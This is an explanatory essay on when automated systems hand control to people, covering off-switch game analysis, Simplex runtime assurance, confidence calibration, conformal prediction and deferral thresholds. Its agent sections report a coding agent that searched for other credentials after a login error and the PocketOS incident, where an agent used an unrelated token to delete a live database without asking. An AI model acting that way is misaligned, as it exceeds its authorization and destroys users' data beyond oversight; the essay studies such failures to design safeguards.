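The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the incident and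 how engineers chose when the system should act.

Engineers could not just make the automatic recovery system act early. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and started a recovery at the limit of their comfort. Engineers used the results to set a 1.5-second margin. A recovery that begins with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance.

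Early switching also wastes the complex controller's abilities, and it happens when engineers can prove safety for only part of the region from which the system can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this on a mobile robot by preparing several backup controllers and calculating in advance where each can recover. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

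A Simplex design also needs a rule for giving control back. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make control switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary. A *latched* design waits for a separate condition, such as a person investigating the problem and approving a restart. Without that approval step, control only passes between machines, and no person has authority over the restart.

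The protection works only while the monitor and the simple controller keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating system fault can crash either of them and leave the machine unprotected, which is a good reason to run them on separate hardware. Engineers also need to know which states are recoverable. They can calculate this from physics for a braking robot, but they have no equation for an action such as deleting a file, so they have to make the action recoverable, for example by delaying it long enough for someone to cancel it.

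### When a system gains by asking

Simplex imposes a stop from outside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would leave the decision to a person without being forced. In its model, a robot tries to maximize a person's payoff but is unsure what that person values. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

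Suppose a program that manages savings is considering selling a client's shares. The sale is worth 10 points if the client would want it and −20 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. The program estimates a 70 percent probability that the client would want the sale.

- Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the client always answers correctly.

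Asking gains 6 points over the next best choice, because the client stops the bad sales and allows the good ones. In general, if U is the value of the action, the gain from asking a perfectly reliable person is:

gain = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from good outcomes, here 7, and the expected loss from bad ones, here 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the program assigns a nonzero probability to both kinds of outcome.

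The gain shrinks as the program becomes more certain or the client becomes less reliable. In this table's last column, the client answers incorrectly 20 percent of the time.

| Program's probability that the client would want the sale | Act alone | Ask a reliable client | Ask an unreliable client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the program is 100 percent sure, it has nothing to learn from the client, so asking gains nothing and does harm if the client answers wrongly. At 95 percent, asking is worthwhile only if the client errs less than about one time in ten. If the client answered at random, the program could never do better by asking than by choosing the better option itself, whether that was acting or doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would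 be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions stock trading in milliseconds, where people cannot process the data fast enough to choose well.

The calculation is vulnerable because it uses the program's own probability. Suppose the program puts the probability at 100 percent when the true figure is 70 percent. It calculates that asking gains nothing, so it sells, although asking would have been worth 6 points more on average. An overconfident system will therefore skip the question when it most needs to ask, and hard stops guard against this.

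The original game also assumes that asking is free and that the person knows everything the system knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the second assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

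| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, the average rises to 1.75, so always deferring is not the best policy here. If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. A request for a decision should therefore include the relevant facts that the system holds. Sharing only some of them is less dependable, because Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

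### What AI agents do when the choice is theirs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, before the monitor became the default, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The off-switch game would predict an increase if harder tasks leave more doubt about what the user wants.

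The reasons for stopping are less reassuring, because most stops were about how to do the work rather than whether to take a particular step. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35 percent of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather test results or diagnostic information, 13 percent to clarify a vague request, 12 percent to ask for missing credentials or access, and only 11 percent to seek approval before an action.

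Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections that the agent had not stopped to ask for.

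These figures count how often Claude asked questions, so they can't give a rate of missed or unnecessary escalations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study also used Claude to classify the sessions, and the Claude Code results come mostly from software work, where people can test the output before relying on it.

In a separate sample of just under a million agent actions, only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. With the monitor on, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

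Anthropic's internal log includes cases where an agent should have asked and didn't. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic calls such behavior "overeager" because the agent is trying to finish the user's task but exceeds what the user authorized.

### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database reports that a similar sequence of events destroyed a live database on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, the agent found that its credentials did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume without first asking a person.

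The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the company had no idea the token could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

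The cloud provider, Railway, already had a suitable safeguard, but it did not cover the route the agent used. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. According to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, deletion commands sent by other programs took effect immediately and customers could not reverse them. The deletion also made the volume's backups appear unavailable, but Railway eventually recovered the data.

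The agent did not escalate, no other check stopped the command, and a supervising person had almost no chance to step in within nine seconds. A trigger based on low confidence might not have helped, because an agent can be confident and wrong about what a command will delete. A hard stop on deleting any live volume would have fired regardless of the agent's confidence. A token limited to managing domains would have been simpler still, keeping the agent inside its operating envelope without anyone having to judge its reasoning.

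Railway now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, however the command is issued. In the template, the fallback state is that the data remains recoverable, and the default if nobody responds is that the deletion goes ahead. The delay protects a live database because its owner will soon notice that something is wrong. For an archive that nobody opens for a month, the template also needs to name someone who will be notified of the deletion on the first day.

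## Estimating when the system is likely to be wrong

Designers cannot directly measure how likely a system is to be wrong on a new case, so many handover triggers rely on signals that tend to correlate with that likelihood.

### Signals and how to compute them

Most programs that sort cases into categories already produce a *predicted probability* for each category, and the highest can serve as the confidence. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Using p alone would treat a confident "no" as low confidence. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) report that their rule for intensive care predictions let through at most 6 percent of them when it used p alone, and 37 to 98 percent, depending on the model and task, when it used the larger value.

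A language model writes in *tokens* (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole answer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that such scores can be a poor guide to correctness when an answer has several valid wordings. For example, the model divides the probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", even though they are the same diagnosis.

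*Disagreement within an ensemble* requires several models trained for the same task. Suppose five models estimate the risk that a borrower will default. For one borrower they give 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 percent, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. For another they give 2, 4, 7, 15 and 22 percent, a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so the second application is the better one to escalate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lists versions that need only one model. An engineer can switch off random parts of a neural network, or alter the input slightly, and measure how much the output changes.

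*Consistency over repeated answers* applies the same idea to a single language model. The designer asks it the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the *semantic entropy*, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all ten of ten answers agree, and 0.80 if they split into groups of seven, two and one.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a percentage. This works even with commercial models that hide their internal probabilities. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, caution that such figures are often poorly calibrated and propose checking them against repeated answers, other models and expert labels, though they have not tested this. They also distinguish weak evidence for a treatment from doubt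 about whether the program has summarized that evidence correctly. A percentage can blur the two, but only doubt about the summary should cause an escalation.

*Distance from the training data* measures how unusual an input is. If incomes in a loan program's training data average $40,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, an applicant who earns $90,000 is five standard deviations away. For images, engineers compare the numerical summaries that a neural network computes. To choose a cut-off, a designer can measure the distance for 99 ordinary cases that were not used in training, then flag any new case farther out than the 95th closest. About 5 percent of ordinary cases will cause a false alarm.

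### Stated and actual accuracy

A signal can rank cases in the right order and still give misleading percentages. To check calibration, a designer groups past predictions by confidence and counts how many were right. Yu and colleagues' main model predicted whether 1,000 intensive care patients would stay longer than 72 hours. Their results allow this comparison:

| Predictions | Number | Average confidence | Actually right |
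|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident, sent to review | 235 | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| More confident, used without review | 765 | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 76.9% | 77.8% |

The model is well calibrated but slightly too cautious about the doubtful cases. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by group size. For these two groups it is about 0.015. Yu and colleagues report 0.029 for the same model, and the figure depends on how an analyst groups the cases.

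Models often need a correction before their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies this closely. Yu and colleagues used *isotonic regression*, which replaces each raw score with the frequency observed among past cases with similar scores, and never gives a higher score a lower probability than a lower score. They fitted it on predictions for patients the model had not trained on, because a model looks more accurate on cases it has already seen than it will be on new ones.

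Calibration alone does not identify the cases to escalate. A program that assigned all these patients a probability of 77.8 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would offer no way to choose which of their cases to escalate.

Language models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for the percentage chance that each answer was right. It graded the results with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25 percent would score 0.1875.

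Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. This comparison can make a model's calibration look worse than it is, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that was right half the time and always gave 50 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show serious miscalibration. It did worse than older Google models, which is a reason to repeat the check after every upgrade. Newer models have since replaced those in the test.

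### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* turns a rough confidence signal into a set of possible answers that contains the right one a chosen percentage of the time. Suppose a program reads chest scans and chooses among three diagnoses, and a hospital wants the set to contain the correct diagnosis 90 percent of the time. The procedure below follows Angelopoulos and Bates, but the numbers are invented.

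1. Collect 99 past scans that the program did not train on, with confirmed diagnoses.
2. Score each scan as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. If it gave the correct diagnosis 0.70, the score is 0.30. Bad mistakes get high scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of scans and α is the permitted miss rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
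4. For a new scan, keep every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Pneumonia |
| Second patient | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 | Pneumonia or heart failure |

A trigger could let the program act on the first scan and send the second to a radiologist, because its set contains two diagnoses.

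The method works because the new scan's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores, as long as all the scans come from the same population. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest old score. This holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor program produces sets too large to be very useful.

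### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. With a single calibration sample of 99 scans, the long-run rate will typically be between about 84 and 95 percent. With 1,000 scans, it will usually be between 88 and 92 percent. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", a word also used for the share of cases a system decides alone.

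The average rate is also a poor guide to how reliable the method is for a particular patient. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B. A method whose sets are always right for group A and always wrong for group B meets the 90 percent target. *CLEAR* (2025) gives an example where a method with a 90 percent guarantee succeeds at most 70 percent of the time on rare inputs. A hospital can calibrate separately for each group it cares about if it has enough cases in each, but guaranteeing the rate for every individual is impossible in general.

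Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the system decides alone. In 1,000 scans, a 90 percent target allows 100 misses, where the program's list of possible diagnoses omits the correct one. If the program acts on the 600 scans for which it lists only one diagnosis, and all the misses are among them, it is wrong on 17 percent of the cases it decides alone. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) advises against using conformal prediction to choose which cases to decide automatically, because other methods suit that purpose better.

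The guarantee also fails when the population changes. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested this on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the following months, and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The target was for 90 percent of the sets to contain the right answer. On five tasks, between 73 and 99.9 percent did, but on the other three, only 12 to 22 percent did. The sets for those three tasks also became smaller, so a rule that sent cases with large sets to a person would have sent fewer of them even as errors increased.

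Standard tests for changed data were little help because they detected a change in all eight tasks, including the one where the model lost almost no performance. A model's reliance on a single input was a better warning sign. Two of the three failed models relied mainly on the sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data appeared again later. Across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, models that depended more on a single input tended to lose more performance (rank correlation 0.85). The measure worked for gradient-boosted decision trees but much less well for neural networks.

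Designers can repair some of this damage. One method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population, which restores the average if the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee the rate for each kind of case. Another method keeps adjusting the cut-off as outcomes arrive. When Lee tried it, the average recovered, but on one task the sets grew to include at least 74 percent of the 459 possible answers.

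### A test in intensive care

Some designers hope to improve on confidence by adding other evidence of trustworthiness. Yu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. Its premise is that a hospital might safely accept lower confidence from a system that explains itself well. The rule combines three numbers between 0 and 1 into a trust score:

T = 0.60C + 0.24E + 0.16S

C is the calibrated confidence, E is a computed measure of explanation quality, and S measures how closely the explanation matches clinical guidelines. The system acts without review if the score T is at least 0.5 + 0.2(1 − E), so a better explanation both raises T and lowers the threshold. This condition is equivalent to 0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70.

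The researchers used records of 5,000 intensive care patients from one US hospital (the MIMIC-IV database), 5,000 from about 200 other US hospitals (eICU), and an older group from the first hospital (MIMIC-III). The main model used data from a patient's first 24 hours to predict a stay of more than 72 hours. On 1,000 test patients it made 222 errors. The table compares the trust score with two other ways of choosing the same number of predictions for review:

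| | Trust score | Confidence alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used without review | 765 | 765 | 765 |
| Errors among those | 141 | 140 | 170 |
| Errors sent to review | 81 | 82 | 52 |

Using the trust score led to the same decision as using confidence alone for 99.4 percent of patients. The decisions were always the same in 18 further combinations of model and dataset, but this was inevitable because the researchers gave every patient in a combination the same average values of E and S.

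Even in the main test, E and S barely varied from one patient to the next, so they could hardly change which cases went to review. They mostly moved the cut-off for the whole model, sometimes for irrelevant reasons. For one model, a small change in how the software filled in missing data raised E from 0.30 to 0.40 and the share of predictions used without review from 52 to 60 percent. The original weights came from a search that used placeholder error rates instead of real outcomes. When the researchers repeated the search with real outcomes, it put all the weight on confidence.

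Three physicians also rated explanations for 50 cases, and their usefulness ratings did not correlate significantly with E (r = −0.15). This part of the study has serious flaws. The explanations came from a different model, and the software that wrote them made mistakes, such as describing normal temperatures as fever. The physicians also knew each patient's outcome and whether the model had been right. The result therefore shows that this version of E is unfit for setting thresholds, but not whether a better measure would work on correct explanations.

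Yu and colleagues then tried a *certified threshold*, which limits the error rate among the cases the system keeps. They fixed 26 possible confidence levels in advance and chose the lowest one for which a statistical test ruled out an error rate above the limit. The tests are strict enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying even one level below 5 percent. For example, a level with 100 calibration cases above it passes a 20 percent limit only if the system gets 8 or fewer of them wrong.

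With a 20 percent limit on wrong predictions, the system used an average of 15 percent of its long-stay predictions under the certified threshold and 77 percent under the default trust rule. In half of the 1,000 random splits of the data, no threshold passed, so the system used no predictions. The default rule stayed within the limit on average, with 18.4 percent of the predictions it used being wrong, but it offered no assurance that it would continue to do so. The certified method had to leave a wide margin because it had only 500 calibration patients. More patients would allow it to certify more predictions.

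For predictions of death in hospital, the method certified a 10 percent error limit while using 86 to 97 percent of predictions. That limit was easy to meet because only 9.2 percent of the eICU patients died. A program that predicted survival for everyone would also have been wrong less than 10 percent of the time, while missing every death. An error limit for such a task should count missed deaths separately.

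The study used past records and did not test the rule in practice. It assumed, for example, that reviewers would correct a fixed share of the errors sent to them. Within those limits, the evidence supports starting with calibrated confidence and adding another signal only if that signal identifies errors that confidence misses.

### Confident errors

Of the main model's 222 errors, 141 passed the trust rule. In one, the model was 78 percent confident that a 77-year-old with normal kidney function and vital signs would have a short stay, but the patient stayed more than 72 hours. Even a well-calibrated model will make some errors of this kind, because predictions made with 82 percent confidence should be wrong 18 percent of the time. A designer can reduce them by raising the threshold, but the system will then escalate more cases. Two other kinds of confident error are harder to deal with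 because raising the threshold may not help.

In the first, *the deciding fact is absent from the input*. Suppose 100 patients with identical files request a renewal, and two of them have started taking an unrecorded herbal remedy that interacts with the drug. A program that is 98 percent confident in every renewal is perfectly calibrated but will be wrong about those two. No calculation can separate them from the other 98 using the files alone, even with more models or repeated answers. The program has to get the fact from somewhere else, for example by asking every patient about new medicines before it renews.

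A model's stated confidence can help when the question itself shows that information is missing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually gave a confidence of about 25 percent, which was correct for a guess. But when a prescription file omits a herbal remedy, nothing in the file shows that it is missing.

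In the second, *an unfamiliar case looks familiar*. In *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions*, Baddou, Dadda and Rzine (2026) trained models to identify motor bearing faults under one set of conditions and tested them under another. When the load torque rose, one model's accuracy fell to 45 percent, but only 23 percent of its predictions had a confidence below 80 percent. At least 32 percent of its predictions were therefore wrong but had a confidence of 80 percent or more.

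The researchers added a second model that used the physics of the bearing, and flagged a case if the two models disagreed or confidence was low. This raised the share of flagged cases to 38 percent. But their figures imply that in at least 16 percent of all cases, both models gave the same wrong answer and no flag appeared. When the motor's speed rose, the same rule flagged 58 percent of cases, although the first model was 93 percent accurate. These figures come from single runs on one dataset, and the confidence scores were uncalibrated, so the exact rates may not carry over to other machines.

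A direct check on torque would have flagged every case in the failed test, but also every case when torque fell, even though both models were 98 percent accurate on those. Distance from the training data has the same weakness as the tests for changed data in Lee's study, because it detects a difference without showing whether the difference matters.

Comparing repeated answers fails to reveal an error when a language model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer each time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such answers with zero semantic entropy, especially from one of the four small models they tested. They added a *correctness probe*, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict whether an answer will be right from the model's internal state as it reads the question.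 The probe gave many of the wrong answers a higher risk than entropy did, and combining the two usually worked better than entropy alone, though the gain was unreliable on the hardest set of medical questions. The tests covered only short factual answers, and larger models may behave differently.

The table shows how far each signal can help with the two harder kinds of confident error.

| Signal | Deciding fact absent | Looks familiar but is not |
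|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | No, if the files are identical | Often not, as in the torque test |
| Ensemble disagreement | Only if a member has the missing fact | Sometimes, if the models use different kinds of information |
| Repeated answers | Only if the gap makes the answers vary | No, if the model repeats its mistake |
| Confidence in words | Only if the question reveals the gap | Unreliable without testing on such cases |
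| Distance from training data | No | Only if it measures the feature that changed |
| Correctness probe | No, if the files are identical | Sometimes, if its labeled examples include similar errors |

To guard against errors that none of these signals can detect, a designer can require the missing information before the system acts, or use a hard stop for actions where a confident mistake would do serious harm. Someone also has to check a random sample of the system's high-confidence decisions, because reviewers who see only escalated cases will never find these errors.

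## Setting the threshold

Once a system can estimate how likely it is to be right, someone must set the threshold below which it hands a case to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much time and money human review takes, and how well people do on the cases they receive.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the system is right about a case, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and c_l the cost of a person's labor in reviewing it. Assume for the moment that the person is always right and answers instantly. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while escalating costs c_l. Escalating is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

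escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose a clinic values the harm from a wrong renewal at $1,000 and a physician's review costs $40. The threshold for p, the probability that the renewal is correct, is 1 − 40/1,000, or 0.96. At p = 0.90, acting without review has an expected cost of $100, so the review is worth paying for. At p = 0.98, the expected cost is $20, which is less than the cost of the review.

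The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss when poor printing makes characters hard to tell apart. The machine could decline to name a character, which engineers now call the *reject option*. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate to the share of characters the machine rejects. Later researchers credit one paper or the other with *Chow's rule*.

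The system can follow the rule without an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors in p matter when they move a case across the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in p raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. If the clinic's program overstates p by 0.05, its real threshold drops from 0.96 to 0.91. It will renew a prescription with a true p of 0.92, at an expected cost of $80, instead of sending it for a $40 review. If the program is overconfident only about some kinds of answer, it may need a separate threshold for each kind, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes.

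Different mistakes often have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule that a system should take the action with the lowest expected cost, unless escalating to a person costs less. Suppose a wrong renewal costs $1,000, a wrong refusal costs $100 and a review costs $40. If q is the probability that a renewal is safe, the expected cost is (1 − q) × $1,000 for renewing and q × $100 for refusing. The program should renew when q is above 0.96, refuse when it is below 0.40, and escalate in between.

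The formula suits cases that are hard because the evidence is mixed. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates these from cases unlike anything in the training data. For an unfamiliar case, p is unreliable, so the system needs a separate trigger for unfamiliar input.

### When people make mistakes and take time

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong, and cases wait while they decide. Let h be the probability that the person is right and d the cost of the delay. Escalating now costs c_l + d + (1 − h) × c_w, because the person's mistakes do harm too. Setting this against (1 − p) × c_w gives:

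escalate when p < h − (c_l + d)/c_w

With a mistake still costing $1,000 and a review $40, the threshold changes as follows:

| Human accuracy (h) | Cost of delay (d) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | $10 | 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 |
| 97% | $200 | 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73 |
| 80% | $10 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| 80% | $200 | 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56 |

When p = 0.90 and the physician is accurate and prompt, acting costs $100 on average and escalating costs $80, so the case should go to the physician. If the delay costs $200, perhaps because the patient is about to run out of pills, escalating costs $270 and the program should act. The program should also act if the physician is prompt but less accurate, with h = 0.80 and d = $10, because escalating then costs $250.

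The threshold can never be higher than h, however cheap the review is. It can also be so low that the system should never escalate. On a yes-or-no question, a system that picks the likelier answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.46 (from h = 0.70 and d = $200) it would never escalate.

The formula assumes that a person's mistake does as much harm as the system's. It also treats d as fixed, although delay grows when cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. The next section covers this problem.

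### Measuring people on the cases they would receive

The h in the formula is people's accuracy on the cases the system would escalate. It can be well below their overall accuracy, because those cases are often hard for people too.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows how large the difference can be, using a stronger AI model in place of the person. A small coding model could pass any of 257 programming tasks to a larger one. The larger model solved 80.9 percent of all the tasks, but only 55.7 percent (54 of 97) of those the small model failed. Shaikh's figures imply that it solved about 96 percent of the rest. Nobody knows in advance which tasks the small model will fail, so an escalated batch contains both kinds. If the small model would solve 30 percent of a batch, and the same rates held, the larger model would solve about 68 percent. A designer who used the overall figure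 of 81 percent would set the threshold 13 points too high.

A trial on past cases, like the one suggested earlier for referral schemes, gives a better value of h if the designer compares the accuracy of people and the system within each band of confidence. In this invented example, review and delay cost $50 and a mistake costs $1,000, so escalation is justified only when people are more accurate than the system by more than 5 percentage points.

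| System's confidence | System right | People right | People's lead | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 98% | 97% | −1 point | System acts |
| 85–95% | 90% | 97% | 7 points | Escalate |
| 70–85% | 78% | 89% | 11 points | Escalate |
| 50–70% | 60% | 63% | 3 points | System acts |

A single threshold would send cases in the bottom band to people, whose involvement would cost more than it adds. Leaving those cases to the system is cheaper, but the system gets 40 percent of them wrong, so they usually belong outside the operating envelope. The test has to include cases the system would normally keep, because the top row can't be filled in without them. CoDoC, the medical imaging system described in the healthcare section, makes a similar comparison.

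### Training the system and the deferral rule together

People's accuracy also varies between cases in which the system is equally confident. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the model should decide them despite its low confidence. The paper proposes *learning to defer*, in which a model trains on past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's decision, and learns what to answer and when to pass. This is equivalent to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

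Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. They simulated a human decision-maker and reversed 30 percent of that person's decisions about younger defendants. The simulated person was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the model handed more of the older defendants' cases to the person. A model with an ordinary reject option, which took no account of where the person was reliable, did worse at every rate of deferral.

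*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains why a threshold added after training can fall short. Suppose a simple model can separate "yes" from "no" only with a straight line, and the cases come from two groups, the larger of which an expert judges perfectly. A model trained alone tries to fit both groups with one line and fits neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Adding a threshold later cannot recover that gain, because the model trained alone never learned the smaller group.

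Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. If s is the share of probability the model gives to an answer, the loss for each training case is:

−log s(correct answer) − log s(defer), with the second term counted only if the expert was right

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the correct answer and, on examples the expert got right, the probability of "defer". In use, the model defers when "defer" scores higher than every answer.

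The gain from joint training depends heavily on the setting. Mozannar and Sontag compared it with training two separate models, one for the task and one for the expert's accuracy, and deferring to the expert when the second model was more confident. On simulated data like the two-group example, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average. On small photographs with a simulated expert, joint training scored 70.1 percent and separate training 62.3 percent with only 2,000 training images, but the advantage averaged about 1 point with the full training set. On a hate speech task, the two methods performed nearly equally well.

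Higher accuracy may also cost more than it saves. In a test with an expert simulated from real people's labels, joint training raised accuracy from 95.1 to 96.3 percent, but it also raised the share of images deferred from 21 to 48 percent. At $50 per deferral and $1,000 per mistake, 1,000 images would cost about $61,300 with joint training and $59,400 without it. The training included no penalty for deferring. The method allows one, and designers should include it, because the model will otherwise defer too often.

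Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the worst-case advantage of training the model and the deferral rule together shrinks as the model becomes more flexible relative to the rule. A very flexible model can learn one group of cases without giving up another. Training in two stages can also use the many cases for which nobody recorded an expert's decision. An organization with a large model and few records of its staff's decisions can therefore reasonably train the model first and work out afterwards where people do better.

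### When the experts change

A model trained jointly with its deferral rule can become weak in the areas its expert covers. If that expert leaves, the organization may have to retrain both the model and the rule, whereas a separate threshold needs only a new measurement of h. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) partly addresses this problem by training on many experts so that the deferral rule can adapt to a new one.

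The same person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If h fell by the same amount, a threshold of 0.92 would drop to about 0.81.

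Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that uses the time and the expert's recent results. They tested it on photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The rule was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the improvement came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

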